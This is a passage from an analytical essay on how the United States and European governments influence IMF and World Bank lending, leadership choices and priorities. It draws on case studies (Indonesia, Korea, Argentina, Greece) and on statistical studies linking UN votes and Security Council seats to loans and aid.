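The pressure then failed. Suharto told his cabinet that it need not fully carry out what he had signed, and began to consider a plan to fix the exchange rate, which the IMF's staff thought would end in disaster. Fischer and a colleague privately asked the US to give Suharto stronger political and financial backing, but Treasury officials were coming to believe that Indonesia could not recover until he left office. The US refused to lend or to support further IMF lending, and the IMF held back a $3 billion instalment planned for mid-March. Australia sent its foreign minister, treasurer and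 central bank governor to Washington to argue for continued support and softer conditions, but neither the Treasury nor Camdessus gave way.

Australia's failure is weaker evidence of American control than it looks, because the Fund had its own reasons to withhold the money. Suharto had broken his promises and replaced the governor of the central bank, so the Treasury and the IMF's management may have agreed on withholding it. Whatever influence Washington had over the Fund, it could not make Suharto carry out the programme.

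### South Korea: trade demands and the banks

South Korea had a much larger economy than Thailand or Indonesia, and about 37,000 American troops were stationed there. When it nearly ran out of foreign currency in November 1997, the Treasury sent a senior official, David Lipton, to Seoul. Blustein reports that Lipton stayed in the hotel where the IMF's mission was negotiating, and that the Koreans knew the mission was consulting him. They had good reason to think they were bargaining with the US government as well as the Fund.

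As conditions of its IMF loan, Korea agreed to raise the ceiling on foreign ownership of listed companies from 26% to 50%, to let foreign banks and brokers expand, and to phase out a scheme that blocked certain Japanese imports. In *Refocusing the IMF* (1998), the economist Martin Feldstein complained that the United States and Japan had long wanted Korea to make several of these changes. He thought the IMF should concentrate on what a country needed to regain access to foreign money.

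There is an economic case for some of these conditions. Badly supervised banks had helped cause the crisis, and letting foreigners buy Korean companies could bring in dollars. It is much harder to see how admitting more Japanese goods would help a country short of foreign currency. That condition seems to have been included to win support from powerful creditors, though it mainly benefited Japan.

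The Treasury and other parts of the US government sometimes pushed in different directions. In his memoir, *In an Uncertain World* (2003), former Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin recalls that foreign-policy and defence officials wanted to help Korea quickly because of the military risk, while he insisted that money would be wasted without a credible programme of reform.

Even after the first agreement, foreign banks kept demanding repayment of short-term loans, and by late December Korea had almost no usable reserves left. The Treasury, the US central bank and their counterparts in other rich countries then pressed their countries' banks to extend the loans. On 24 December the IMF and the creditor governments announced that they would speed up $10 billion of support. In January the banks agreed in principle to exchange about $24 billion of short-term debt for longer-term loans guaranteed by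 the Korean government.

The IMF had no authority over private banks in New York, Tokyo or Frankfurt. Only their home governments could apply that kind of pressure, so a powerful member's involvement made the rescue work better. Japan had done something similar in August, when Japanese banks promised to keep their credit lines to Thailand open.

The risk of contagion is a strong explanation for the size of the Korean loan. Korea was one of the world's larger economies, the crisis had already spread across several countries, and a default would have hit foreign banks directly, so the IMF would surely have lent on a very large scale whatever the Treasury wanted. American influence is easier to see in the trade and ownership conditions, and in the timing of the banks' concession.

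### Argentina, 2018: powerful friends in advance

In June 2018 the Fund approved its largest loan ever, $50 billion for Mauricio Macri's government in Argentina, and in October it raised the total to $57 billion. Macri's market-friendly reforms were popular in Washington and other capitals. According to the IMF's official evaluation, *Argentina* (2021), the programme missed its objectives and completed only four of its twelve planned reviews.

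In *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy in the 2018 Stand-By Arrangement for Argentina*, written for the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office, de Las Casas and Pérez-Verdía (2024) drew on confidential documents and interviews with staff, directors and Argentine officials. They found that the biggest shareholders backed the loan from the outset. Just before the negotiations, Argentine officials met senior people at the US Treasury to ask for support on the Board, and left more confident that they would get the money. They add that large emerging economies often hold such meetings.

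The evaluators also found "significant political pressure" from some member governments, although management shielded the staff from most of it. Some staff believed the Fund had decided in May to lend and then worked backwards to show that Argentina met the criteria for such a large loan. Senior staff said they had recommended the loan on its economic merits. The evaluators found no evidence that the Fund had broken its lending policy, but they thought the criteria were vague enough to leave a great deal to judgment. When the IMF Board discussed the loan in 2021, a few directors questioned whether it had followed the rules, and directors thought the Board could have been involved earlier and more deeply.

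Macri publicly thanked Donald Trump for supporting the deal, but many other G20 governments had supported it too. This suggests that a group of powerful members influenced the loan, with the US probably the most important. Contagion was a weaker argument for this loan than it had been in 1995. Staff and management mistakenly thought that Argentina was basically solvent and that IMF money would bring investors back, but they could have made that mistake without political pressure.

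### Argentina, 2025: did Washington urge the loan?

The Fund paid out $45 billion under the 2018 agreement, and Argentina still owed most of it when Javier Milei's government asked for more. On 11 April 2025 the Board approved another $20 billion, with $12 billion available immediately. Three days later Treasury Secretary Bessent visited Buenos Aires to show his support. GZERO Media's claim that the IMF lent "at American urging" is plausible but hard to confirm, because Board minutes stay closed for years.

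In its 2025 announcement, the IMF justified the loan by citing Argentina's progress in cutting its budget deficit and inflation, and did not mention Washington. That omission is only weak evidence that Washington had no influence. The IMF (2018) also gave purely economic reasons for its 2018 loan, saying it would restore market confidence and reduce inflation, and the political pressure entered the official record only later.

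The IMF had its own reason to lend, because Argentina was its largest debtor and a default would have damaged the Fund's finances. Fear of contagion is a less convincing explanation, since Argentina had largely been shut out of foreign bond markets for years and international investors had less money to lose there than in the 1990s.

American support became explicit that autumn. The peso came under pressure again after Milei's party lost a provincial election in September. In October the Treasury bought pesos and offered Argentina a $20 billion currency swap, which let it trade pesos for dollars and reverse the trade later. The money came from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Clinton had used for Mexico. Shortly before Argentina's congressional elections, which Milei's party won, Trump said that the US would not be so generous if Milei lost.

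The US very likely urged the IMF in the spring to lend to Milei's government. Six months later, it was willing to risk $20 billion of its own money on him and openly tied its help to an election, so it would have had little reason to stay neutral about the IMF loan. Whether the urging changed the IMF's decision is much less certain, because the Fund already had so much money at stake in Argentina that it might have lent a similar amount to a government Washington disliked.

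## How did the IMF come to change its rules for Greece?

In 2001 the IMF agreed to lend Argentina eight times its quota, and within months the country defaulted. In response, the Fund restricted its own freedom to make very large loans. In 2002 its Executive Board adopted tests that a country had to pass before it could borrow more than the normal limits allowed. The Board changed the most important of these tests in May 2010 while approving a loan to Greece, and this time the members with the most at stake were European.

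### The test that Greece failed

*Living with Rules* (Schadler 2016) lists four tests. The country's need for money had to exceed the normal lending limits. There had to be "a high probability" that its public debt was sustainable in the medium term. It needed a realistic prospect of borrowing from private investors again before its IMF loan fell due, and its programme needed a reasonably strong chance of success. A country that failed the debt test could still qualify by restructuring, which means getting creditors to accept less money or later payment.

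The staff who proposed the tests in 2002 warned that too much discretion left the Fund open to pressure to lend where success was unlikely. The Board also discussed whether the risk of a crisis spreading should count in a borrower's favour. Many directors objected that this would favour larger members, and the Board left it out of the tests.

Roughly speaking, debt is sustainable if a government can stop it from growing faster than the economy without cuts that the country cannot bear. The arithmetic, with everything measured against GDP, is:

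next year's debt = this year's debt × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) − primary surplus

The primary surplus is the budget surplus before interest payments. For example, a country with debt of 150% of GDP that pays 5% interest needs a primary surplus of 2.9% of GDP to keep that ratio steady if its economy grows by 3% a year, including inflation. It needs 7.5% with no growth, and 12.4% if the economy shrinks by 3%. The tax rises and spending cuts that produce a surplus also tend to shrink the economy, and Greece could not compensate by devaluing its currency because it uses the euro.

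The IMF's staff forecast that Greek debt would peak at about 150% of GDP and fall to 120% by 2020. In his testimony to Congress, *Lessons from the IMF Bailout of Greece*, the journalist Paul Blustein (2017) points out that this forecast assumed a primary surplus of about 6% of GDP every year from 2014 to 2020, an assumption he calls absurd. Five days before the Board met, the Fund's chief economist, Olivier Blanchard, warned in a confidential memo that the programme would probably go off track even if Greece did everything it promised.

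Blustein thinks hardly anyone at the IMF believed Greece passed the debt test. *The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal* (2016), from the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, reports more disagreement. Some senior officials thought Greece could manage without restructuring, some wanted to restructure at once, and others doubted the debt was sustainable but thought restructuring too risky or too slow. They compromised by calling the debt sustainable, but not with a high probability. That meant Greece failed the test, so the IMF had to change the test or refuse the loan.

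### What the directors were told

On 15 April the staff sent the directors a short note with a preliminary judgment that Greece would meet all four tests. Several directors asked how much the Fund planned to lend, but nobody told them until 2 May, the day the euro area's finance ministers announced the package. Directors normally had two weeks to study a loan request, but the full documents for the meeting on Sunday 9 May arrived only on 5 and 6 May.

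IMF staff put the new rule in three sentences of their report, inside a routine assessment of whether Greece met the tests. They wrote that the "high risk of international systemic spillover effects" justified the loan despite the doubts about Greece's debt, and that the same approach would be available in similar cases. This became known as the systemic exemption. De Las Casas (2016), in *The IMF Executive Board and the Euro Area Crisis*, reports that management had been considering how to change the rule since at least the end of April. At an internal meeting, officials worried that a visible change might damage the programme's credibility with investors, and staff noted that they could make the change "quietly" by putting it in the report.

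According to a leaked memo, which the human-rights group Equipo Nizkor published as *Minutes of the IMF board meeting on the Greek Bailout* (2010), the Swiss director complained that the staff had "silently" changed the rule. The directors for Australia, Brazil and Iran supported him. Others proposed an exception for Greece alone, but the Fund's chief lawyer said that the Board had no power to exempt one member from a general policy, and that approving the loan meant approving the rule change. Directors who wanted to help Greece but keep the old rule therefore could not vote for both. Nobody voted against the loan or abstained, though one director later told Schadler that he had felt "cornered".

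The Board had approved €30 billion, or 3,212% of Greece's quota. The normal limit was 600%, and South Korea had held the record with about 1,940%. Euro-area governments promised another €80 billion.

### A rescue for whom?

The directors for Argentina, Brazil, India, Russia and Switzerland regretted that the programme did not include debt restructuring. Brazil's director said people might see the programme as "a bailout of Greece's private debt holders, mainly European financial institutions", according to Greek World Media's *Secret IMF documents reveal extent of concern about 2010 Greek bailout* (2013). The official loans would let Greece repay its bonds in full as they fell due, so banks could recover their money while taxpayers in other countries took on the risk that Greece would never repay. The Dutch, French and German directors assured the Board that their countries' banks would broadly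 keep their Greek debt. The Press Project's *IMF leak European banks had committed to maintain exposure in Greek bonds* reports that European banks broke this promise.

There were serious reasons not to restructure immediately. Greece owed bondholders €8.5 billion on 19 May, and two legal experts estimated that even an efficient restructuring would take five to six months. About 90% of the bonds lacked clauses letting a majority of holders accept a deal for everyone. The collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 had shown how fast losses could spread, and the euro area had no fund ready to protect its other weak members.

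Protecting banks from losses was also a way to stop the crisis from spreading, so we can't infer from the programme's design which of the two its supporters cared about more. However, the Fund's analysis of the danger was thin, and the evaluators saw no rigorous study of how investors would behave if Greece did *not* restructure. The Fund had learned from earlier crises that when a country's ability to repay is in doubt, private lenders rush to get out, which leaves the country owing more to official lenders, who expect to be repaid first.

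### How Europe prevailed

European governments had nearly a third of the votes on the Board, too few to approve a loan alone but enough to influence the decision long before the Board met. In January 2010 the Managing Director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, met Greece's prime minister and finance minister secretly in a hotel kitchen in Davos. He told them that, because of those votes, the Fund could not lend without European support. On 9 May six European directors issued a joint statement in favour of the loan. The European directors could also learn about the negotiations from their own governments, while most other directors had to rely on what the Fund's management told them.

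By custom the head of the IMF is a European, and Strauss-Kahn was a former French finance minister and possible presidential candidate. But Blustein (2015) interviewed dozens of participants for *Laid Low* and found no convincing evidence that Strauss-Kahn put his career first. He seems to have been worried about the Fund, which had had few crises to manage between about 2003 and 2008 and had cut its staff. He thought that exclusion from the euro crisis would be "lethal" to it, and an American or Brazilian in his job might well have felt the same.

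To get the Fund involved, Strauss-Kahn offered European officials the leading role. The IMF joined the European Commission and the European Central Bank in what became known as the troika. According to *The IMF's Role in the Troika* (2016), the Eurogroup, made up of the euro area's finance ministers, created this arrangement, and the IMF implicitly accepted it by taking part. The Commission negotiated on the ministers' behalf, which exposed IMF staff's technical judgments to political pressure from early on. The evaluators reject the label "junior partner" for the Fund, but Strauss-Kahn accepted it when Blustein put it to him.

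The governments' refusal to restructure Greek debt probably mattered most. They were providing 73% of the money and made it conditional on Greece agreeing not to restructure. In late April, on Strauss-Kahn's instructions, IMF officials secretly discussed restructuring with French and German finance officials in a Washington hotel. But Jean-Claude Trichet, head of the European Central Bank, was fiercely opposed. On 24 April he, Strauss-Kahn and Olli Rehn, the European commissioner for economic and monetary affairs, told the Greek finance minister not to raise the subject. Greece needed far more than the IMF could lend alone, so the IMF could either accept the governments' terms or refuse to take part.

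No European government seems to have asked for the exemption. Schadler, a former IMF official who had earlier accused the Fund of bowing to European pressure, found no evidence that any government official was directly involved in the change. Many of the officials she interviewed were not fully aware that the rule existed. European governments had settled the outcome, and the IMF's own officials then changed the rule to permit it. This is still strong evidence of influence, because the tests were supposed to stop governments from settling the outcome.

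### Did Washington want the loan too?

European members did not have enough votes to decide alone. The United States had about a sixth of the votes, which brought their combined share to roughly half. The evaluators concluded that members with a majority of the votes preferred not to restructure Greece's debt at the outset. Talley (2014) reports that the United States, Germany and France were among the countries that feared a restructuring would hurt their banks.

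According to the leaked memo, the US director criticised the euro area's "piecemeal" communication at the Board meeting and stressed that Greece would have to repay the IMF before its European lenders. The memo does not list the United States among the countries whose directors wanted restructuring. In a policy paper for the Greek research institute ELIAMEP, Katerina Sokou argues that President Obama helped keep Greece in the euro but preferred to leave decisions about debt relief to the Europeans.

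The Irish rescue that November supports the same conclusion. IMF staff wanted senior bondholders of Irish banks to bear some of the losses. The troika rejected the idea after the finance ministers of the G-7, which includes the United States, discussed it by phone with Trichet and Strauss-Kahn.

The United States wanted a rescue in 2010 and was at least willing to accept one without restructuring, so Europe did not overcome American resistance and may not have faced any. The case shows that European governments could set the terms of an IMF programme when the Fund's largest member did not object, but not what would have happened if the United States had insisted on restructuring.

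### What the evaluations found

Greece did much worse than the staff had forecast. Its economy shrank by about a quarter between 2008 and 2015. In March and April 2012 private creditors finally accepted a restructuring worth about €100 billion to Greece, but debt still reached 177% of GDP in 2014.

The IMF's *Greece* (2013), a review of the first loan by the Fund's own staff, acknowledged that the programme had failed to restore confidence or growth. It said that restructuring the debt at the start "would have been better for Greece" but that the Fund's European partners would not accept it. Rehn, the European commissioner, replied that he did not recall Strauss-Kahn ever proposing it. Both accounts could be true, since Strauss-Kahn had explored the idea in secret and may never have raised it with the partners who would have rejected it.

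In 2016 the Independent Evaluation Office strongly criticised how the Fund had made the decision, though it did not judge whether the loan was right. It found that management had followed the rules on consulting the Board only in a "perfunctory manner", and urged the Fund to leave less room for political intervention in technical analysis. It also said that earlier discussion might not have changed the decision. The directors whom de Las Casas interviewed went further and thought better consultation would have made little or no difference. If they were right, the secrecy denied other members a proper debate but probably did not change the outcome.

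### Repeal, and a refusal to lend

The Fund used the exemption again to approve loans of more than 2,300% of quota to two other euro-area countries, Ireland in December 2010 and Portugal in May 2011. It also relied on the exemption in every later review of the Greek, Irish and Portuguese loans. Several directors had asked to return to the subject soon after the Greek decision, but the Board did not discuss the exemption until 2013.

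The Board abolished the systemic exemption on 20 January 2016. The staff argued that it delayed necessary action on debt, encouraged reckless lending, and might not stop a crisis from spreading. Under the new rule, a country whose debt may be unsustainable can still get a very large loan if financing from other sources, which can include a debt restructuring, improves its position enough.

US pressure also contributed to the repeal. Congress had held up a reform of IMF quotas since 2010, and when it agreed to the reform, it required the Treasury to seek an end to the exemption. The US Treasury's *2016 IMF Policy Report* (2016) credits "active U.S. support" for the change. The US can veto changes to quotas but not to lending rules, so the quota reform gave Congress leverage it otherwise lacked. But IMF staff had proposed abolishing the exemption in 2014, so the Americans were pushing for something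 that many in the Fund already wanted.

By then the Fund had become much less accommodating towards Europe. Greece drew only 43% of its second IMF loan, approved in 2012, and the IMF completed its last review of the loan in May 2014. When the euro area arranged a third rescue in 2015, the IMF refused to lend more unless European governments granted debt relief.

When the Fund refused to lend, the European governments still had a large block of votes, and another former French finance minister, Christine Lagarde, now led the Fund. Votes and a European head were therefore not enough to guarantee a loan. In 2010 the Fund had also been eager to take part, with a default only days away and memories of Lehman's collapse still fresh. But refusing did not give the Fund control over the European governments, which had enough money to support Greece without it and did so.

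## Who chooses the leaders and priorities of the IMF and the World Bank?

By custom, an American heads the World Bank, a European heads the IMF, and another American is the IMF's second-in-command. This custom is unwritten, but every permanent head of the two bodies since the 1940s has fitted it. American and European governments still guard these posts closely, even though a European head could not guarantee Europe an IMF loan in 2015.

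### The rules and the custom

Under the founding treaties, each body's executive directors choose its head, and they can do so by a simple majority of the votes cast. Any director can nominate a candidate from any member country. In 2011 both bodies promised an open selection based on merit. The IMF's Managing Director appoints the deputies, subject to the Board's approval, but BusinessWorld notes that the United States "traditionally nominates" the most senior one.

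The custom survives partly because of how the votes are divided. The United States and the European governments together hold a little under half of the votes at each body, and Japan's votes give them a majority, but neither side can elect a leader alone. In 2011 the US backed Christine Lagarde of France to lead the IMF over Agustín Carstens, the head of Mexico's central bank. A year later, European governments backed the American candidate to lead the World Bank. They need not have made an explicit deal, because each side knew it would want the other's votes again.

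The United States also has some say over which European gets the job. In 2000 the Clinton administration rejected Germany's first candidate for the IMF, Caio Koch-Weser, although the EU had endorsed him. Germany then put forward Horst Köhler. European governments have generally accepted whichever American the White House chose, but in 2007 their pressure helped force out the World Bank's president, Paul Wolfowitz, over a pay rise he had arranged for his partner.

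### Who stood in 2012, 2019 and 2023

In 2012 the American candidate for president of the World Bank faced formal rivals for the first time. President Obama nominated Jim Yong Kim, a physician who ran Dartmouth College and had little background in economics or finance. South Africa, Angola and Nigeria nominated Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, Nigeria's finance minister and a former managing director of the Bank. Brazil nominated José Antonio Ocampo, a former finance minister of Colombia. Ocampo withdrew three days before the decision, complaining that the choice was being based on politics rather than merit. The Board chose Kim over Okonjo-Iweala and acknowledged that the finalists had support from different countries.

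Okonjo-Iweala had far more relevant experience than Kim, so merit alone probably didn't decide the contest. But the United States also won because the other members didn't unite against it. Russia backed Kim, and Colombia declined to nominate Ocampo, its own citizen.

The US nominee ended up unopposed in the next two open contests for World Bank president. In 2019 the Board unanimously chose David Malpass, a US Treasury official. Lebanon had nominated a banker, Ziad Hayek, but withdrew his name, which Hayek blamed on pressure from other governments. In 2023 the Board chose Ajay Banga, President Biden's nominee and a former head of Mastercard. Russia reportedly abstained.

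The IMF also had a single candidate in 2019. The real contest was among EU governments, which voted between Kristalina Georgieva of Bulgaria and Jeroen Dijsselbloem of the Netherlands. Georgieva was 66, and the Fund's rules barred anyone aged 65 or over from starting the job, so its members abolished the age limit to let the EU's choice take the post.

A candidate may run unopposed because everybody likes them or because nobody sees any point in opposing them. The 2012 challenge may have made Washington choose more carefully, in which case the other members influenced the choice of Banga without ever winning a vote. Banga was born and educated in India and had a long business career, which made him easier for developing countries to accept than another Treasury official would have been.

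### The second post and the chief economist

In July 2025 the IMF (2025) announced that its first deputy managing director, Gita Gopinath, was leaving. US Treasury Secretary Bessent then told reporters that his department was considering "three very strong candidates" to replace her. In September he chose his chief of staff, Daniel Katz, and the IMF appointed him.

This post has had ties to the Treasury before. David Lipton, whom the Treasury sent to Seoul during the Korean crisis of 1997, held it from 2011 to 2020, and his successor, Geoffrey Okamoto, came directly from the Treasury. Gopinath was an academic who had already been the Fund's chief economist. Katz owes his duty to the Fund like any other official, but he has less need than Summers did in the 1990s to call a friend in management, and Bessent can expect him to know what the Treasury wants.

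His appointment may also have benefited the Fund. The Asia Business Daily's *Katz, U.S. Treasury Chief of Staff, Nominated as IMF's Second-in-Command* cites a Financial Times prediction that IMF staff would welcome it as a sign of better relations with the administration. The newspaper also expected the Fund's position on tariffs to shift.

The United States has no customary claim to the post of IMF chief economist, but in September 2026 the Financial Times reported that American politics had affected that appointment too. According to a summary of the story by ECO (2026), a Portuguese news site, the IMF was preparing to announce that it had chosen Ricardo Reis, a professor at the London School of Economics, but backed out at the last minute after learning that he had criticized Donald Trump's tariffs. Reis had warned in 2025 that the tariffs would cause a new wave of inflation, and later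 said on a podcast that they would make American production harder, costlier and less efficient.

The Fund denied the story. Its spokeswoman, Julie Kozack, said that the IMF does not exclude candidates because of their academic research, even if that research criticises a member's policies (Jornal Económico, *FMI nega ter afastado Ricardo Reis por críticas à política económica*, 2026). People close to the process pointed out that the IMF had also warned that the tariffs could raise American inflation. Kozack's statement doesn't rule out excluding a candidate for podcast remarks, which aren't academic research, but the Financial Times relied on unnamed sources and the Fund keeps its selections confidential.

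The job went to Silvana Tenreyro, a former Bank of England policymaker who also teaches at the London School of Economics. She too thinks tariffs harm growth, but the Financial Times' sources described her as less vocal about the administration. If the story is true, Washington avoided having a prominent critic as chief economist, though it did not gain an ally. It may not have had to ask for this. The reports do not say that any American official objected to Reis, and the Fund's managers could have dropped him because they expected an objection.

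### What Washington asked for, and what it got

Bessent's complaint in April 2025 about the IMF's climate and gender work belonged to a longer list of demands. Schonhardt (2025), in *Bessent accuses World Bank and IMF of climate ‘mission creep’*, reported that he also pressed the World Bank to put more money into fossil fuels. The administration had a credible threat behind its demands, because it was reviewing American membership of international bodies and went on to leave dozens of them. This is where five of the demands stood in October 2026:

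| US demand | Position in October 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller climate and gender units at the IMF | The IMF chose to fold both into one unit with a broader economic role | Met |
| World Bank finance for nuclear power | The Bank lifted its ban in June 2025 | Met |
| World Bank finance for oil and gas extraction | The Bank has not formally dropped its ban | Not met |
| An end to World Bank lending to China | The Bank plans to lend up to $2 billion more by 2031, then stop | Partly met |
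| Stronger IMF criticism of trade surpluses | The IMF presses China more, but Washington wants it to go further | Partly met |

Bessent (2025) listed the merger of the IMF units as progress in *Statement by Scott Bessent*. GZERO Media dated the Treasury's welcome for the merger to October 2026, a year later. Bessent also said in the 2025 statement that management had removed "extraneous, non-core issues" from the Board's work programme. The Fund still works on climate, though, and in October 2026 Bessent complained about its Resilience and Sustainability Trust, which makes long-term loans for problems such as climate change.

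When Bessent gave his April 2025 speech, the World Bank's president, Banga, was already asking its shareholders to end the ban on nuclear power and make natural gas projects easier to approve, according to Business Day (2025). The shareholders agreed to nuclear power within two months. Several of them, including Britain, France and Germany, had reservations about financing gas extraction, according to press reports at the time. In an October 2026 statement reported by the news agency IANS, Bessent was still calling on the Bank to "formally retire" its ban on extraction. The United States and the Bank's American president both wanted a change in policy on gas, but their support was not enough to secure it.

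The end of lending to China has a longer history. Oneindia's *US: Treasury slams World Bank lending to rich countries like China* reports that Malpass, then at the Treasury, complained that the Bank was ignoring its own policy of moving richer borrowers off its loans. The Bank starts to consider this once a country's annual income per person passes a threshold, which was then $6,895. China's was just over $8,200, but Uruguay was still eligible to borrow at $15,200. The Bank was therefore not making an exception for China. Malpass later ran the Bank for four years without ending the loans, and it lent China $750 million in 2025.

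The World Bank's *China Country Partnership Framework (CPF) FY26-31* caps lending to China at $2 billion over the period, after which lending should "in principle" end. Spread over five years, that is at most $400 million a year, about half the 2025 amount. A US Treasury spokesperson called the plan "a step in the right direction", according to the Straits Times' *World Bank to phase out lending to China by 2031, source says*. The Bank and China agreed on the plan, which did not need a Board vote.

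US pressure may have brought forward the end of the Bank's lending to China, but that lending had been falling under presidents of both American parties since it peaked at $2.4 billion in 2017. Ma (2026), in *China's World Bank journey hits lending limit*, attributes the change to China's growing wealth as well as American pressure. China has become the largest government lender to other countries and contributes to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. The World Bank (2026) has also set Poland, a close American ally, on course to stop borrowing after 2031.

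On trade surpluses, the IMF used its 2025 review of China's economy to urge Beijing to rely more on domestic consumption. GZERO Media says the Fund confirmed that it was responding to American calls for an "orderly rebalancing", which is unusually direct evidence of American influence. But the Fund had been giving China similar advice since the 2000s. In October 2026, Bessent warned that the Fund must speak up more about exchange rates and state support for industry or "risk being sidelined".

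### Did other members want the same things?

Several of these changes had support outside the United States. The Straits Times reports that "the United States and other countries" had long wanted the World Bank to stop lending to China, and many other governments worry about cheap Chinese exports. The demands were also not all unique to the Trump administration. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, called many of Bessent's prescriptions "standard Treasury fare".

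The reduction in climate and gender work is the best evidence of American influence, because many European governments had supported that work and the Fund changed course soon after Bessent attacked it. Management could also make this change easily, since reorganising staff doesn't require members to change a lending policy. Ending the ban on oil and gas extraction, however, would need the Bank's other shareholders to agree. Five demands are too few to establish a pattern, but these two outcomes fit Stone's view that a leading state can influence executives more easily than assemblies of governments.

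Members have also disagreed about the wording of joint statements. In October 2025 the IMF's steering committee of finance ministers failed to agree on a joint communiqué for the eighth meeting in a row. Its Saudi chair issued his own statement instead, which the Bretton Woods Project (2025), a group critical of both institutions, thought too close to the American position. In October 2026 the United States pressed the other members to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks* (2026) reports that they settled on a compromise, "advanced intelligence technologies". The text also kept part of the climate issue by mentioning "more frequent extreme weather events".

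### Why vote shares hardly change

More votes could give other members more influence over appointments and priorities. China still has slightly fewer IMF votes than Japan, although its economy is more than four times as large at market exchange rates.

The Fund cannot cut a member's quota without its consent, so in practice a country's share rises only when its quota grows faster than the others. If China alone received enough new votes to go from about 6% to 12%, the total would grow by 6.7% and the American share would fall from 16.49% to about 15.5%. If the total grew by 10% and the United States received none of the new votes, its share would drop just below 15% and it would lose its veto over decisions that need 85% of the votes. Any large shift in votes therefore requires either the US to give up its veto, which it can refuse to do, or Congress to approve a larger American quota.

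Congress can take years to approve an IMF reform. In December 2010, the IMF's governors approved one that doubled total quotas and shifted about six percentage points of quota share to large emerging economies and other under-represented members. The Obama administration supported it, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and it took effect the following month. China and the other members that gained votes waited five years, even though nearly every government had already agreed to the change.

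The increase agreed in the 16th quota review in 2023 would not help these countries, because it raises every quota by the same proportion. Fitzgerald, in *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*, reports that Georgieva was optimistic in April 2026 that Congress would approve the increase. In mid-October Bessent was still trying to secure that approval.

In April 2026 Bessent said in *Secretary Bessent IMFC-DC Statement* that future reviews must be based on the Fund's need for money and that any shift in shares requires a new quota formula. In October he said that the Fund has enough money. If both statements hold, there will be no reason to start another review, and so no opportunity to shift votes. At the World Bank, he said in 2025 that members had reached no consensus on redistributing votes and that work on it should end. In April 2026 he welcomed the end of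 that work.

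## Does great-power influence show up across many loans?

Journalists and official historians wrote about Mexico, South Korea, Argentina and Greece because those rescues were large and controversial, so the four cases are a poor guide to how often politics affects lending. Since the 1990s, political scientists and economists have compared hundreds of loans to see whether countries that matter to Washington get better treatment than otherwise similar countries.

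It is hard to find countries that are similar enough to isolate the effect of friendship with the United States. A friendly government may also run policies that the IMF's economists like, or owe more to Western banks. In *The High Politics of IMF Lending* (1999), the political scientist Strom Thacker recounts that Argentina's voting record at the United Nations went from one of the most anti-American to one similar to Turkey's between 1990 and 1991. At about the same time, Argentina stabilised its economy by fixing the peso to the dollar. If the IMF then became more willing to lend to Argentina, either change could be the reason.

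Researchers usually handle this by recording each country's debts, reserves, income and other such factors, then checking whether politics still helps predict its loans after accounting for them. But this only accounts for measured differences.

### How to measure closeness to the United States

Most studies use votes in the UN General Assembly. A vote on the Assembly's recommendations has few consequences for a government and may show what that government really thinks. The US State Department publishes a yearly list of ten to fifteen "key votes" on which it lobbied other countries, which lets researchers ignore resolutions that the US didn't care about.

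Other studies measure American interest in a country by how much American aid it gets. Aid shows where the US government is willing to spend money, but poor countries also get aid because they are poor. Trade with the United States and debts to American banks show commercial interests better than diplomatic ones.

In *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?*, a conference paper that re-tests much of this research, Copelovitch and Powers (2021) argue that voting records measure the wrong thing. A country can agree with the United States about most resolutions without being important to it. Its score can also jump from one year to the next because the Assembly debated different subjects, even if the government's views stayed the same. And some governments vote with the United States because they fear losing aid, so their votes reflect American pressure rather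 than friendship.

### UN votes and IMF loans

Thacker studied 87 developing countries from 1985 to 1994. He scored each country on each key vote, giving 1 for agreeing with the United States, 0 for disagreeing and 0.5 for abstaining or being absent, then averaged the scores for each year. He tested whether this average, or a change in it, helped predict whether the IMF would approve a loan, after accounting for the country's balance of payments, debts, income and past record with the Fund.

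Countries that moved towards the United States were more likely to get a loan, but closeness to it made no reliable difference. Thacker estimates that a country with average economic figures has a 21% chance of a loan the next year if it goes from disagreeing with the US on everything to agreeing half the time. The chance is 15% if it agrees on everything two years running, and only 8% if it slips from full agreement to three-quarters. This looks more like payment for changing sides than a reward for loyalty.

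Thacker found no reliable effect of American exports or investment on IMF lending. He did find that countries that had previously had an IMF programme cancelled were somewhat more likely to get a new loan, which is odd if the Fund lends on economic merit alone. But he notes that a country that has borrowed once may simply be more willing to ask again.

Thacker's main result depends on changes in votes, so the Assembly's shifting agenda is a serious problem for it. The Argentine problem also remains, since a new government often changes its foreign and economic policies together. Thacker thought results like these would strongly suggest American control of the Fund but not directly confirm it.

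### What a seat on the Security Council is worth

A better test would use something that makes a country important to Washington for reasons unrelated to its economy. Temporary seats on the Security Council come fairly close to this. An elected member has a vote for two years and cannot stand for immediate re-election, so its diplomatic value rises when it joins and falls on a known date when its term ends. This resembles a natural experiment, in which chance or a fixed rule, rather than a researcher, decides who gets the treatment.

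Regional groups nominate candidates for the elected Security Council seats and the General Assembly votes on them, so membership is not random. Brazil, for example, serves far more often than Laos. But Kuziemko and Werker (2006) point out in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* that luck largely decides whether the Council matters while a country is on it. When Cameroon and Angola campaigned for their seats, they could not have known that they would be members when the United States was seeking support for invading Iraq.

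Kuziemko and Werker compared the American aid each developing country received in different years from 1946 to 2001. On average, US aid rose by 59% when a country joined the Council. They then sorted the years into three groups by the number of New York Times articles that mentioned the Council. Members got essentially no extra aid in the years with the fewest articles, but their aid rose by nearly 170% in the years with the most. Aid did not rise in the year before a country's election to the Council, but it was higher in the election year and during the term, and roughly returned to its old level afterwards.

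The average developing country in their data received about $26 million a year from the United States, in 1996 dollars. A rise of 59% would add about $16 million a year, and a rise of 170% about $45 million. But few countries received close to the average amount. Some received enormous sums, and many received little or nothing.

The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. The 59% figure falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for ruling out chance, and the 170% drops to about 110% after allowing for income per person, which also removes more than a quarter of the data. In Kuziemko and Werker's 2004 draft, American economic aid rose by 77% in a typical important year. (The published figures include military aid.)

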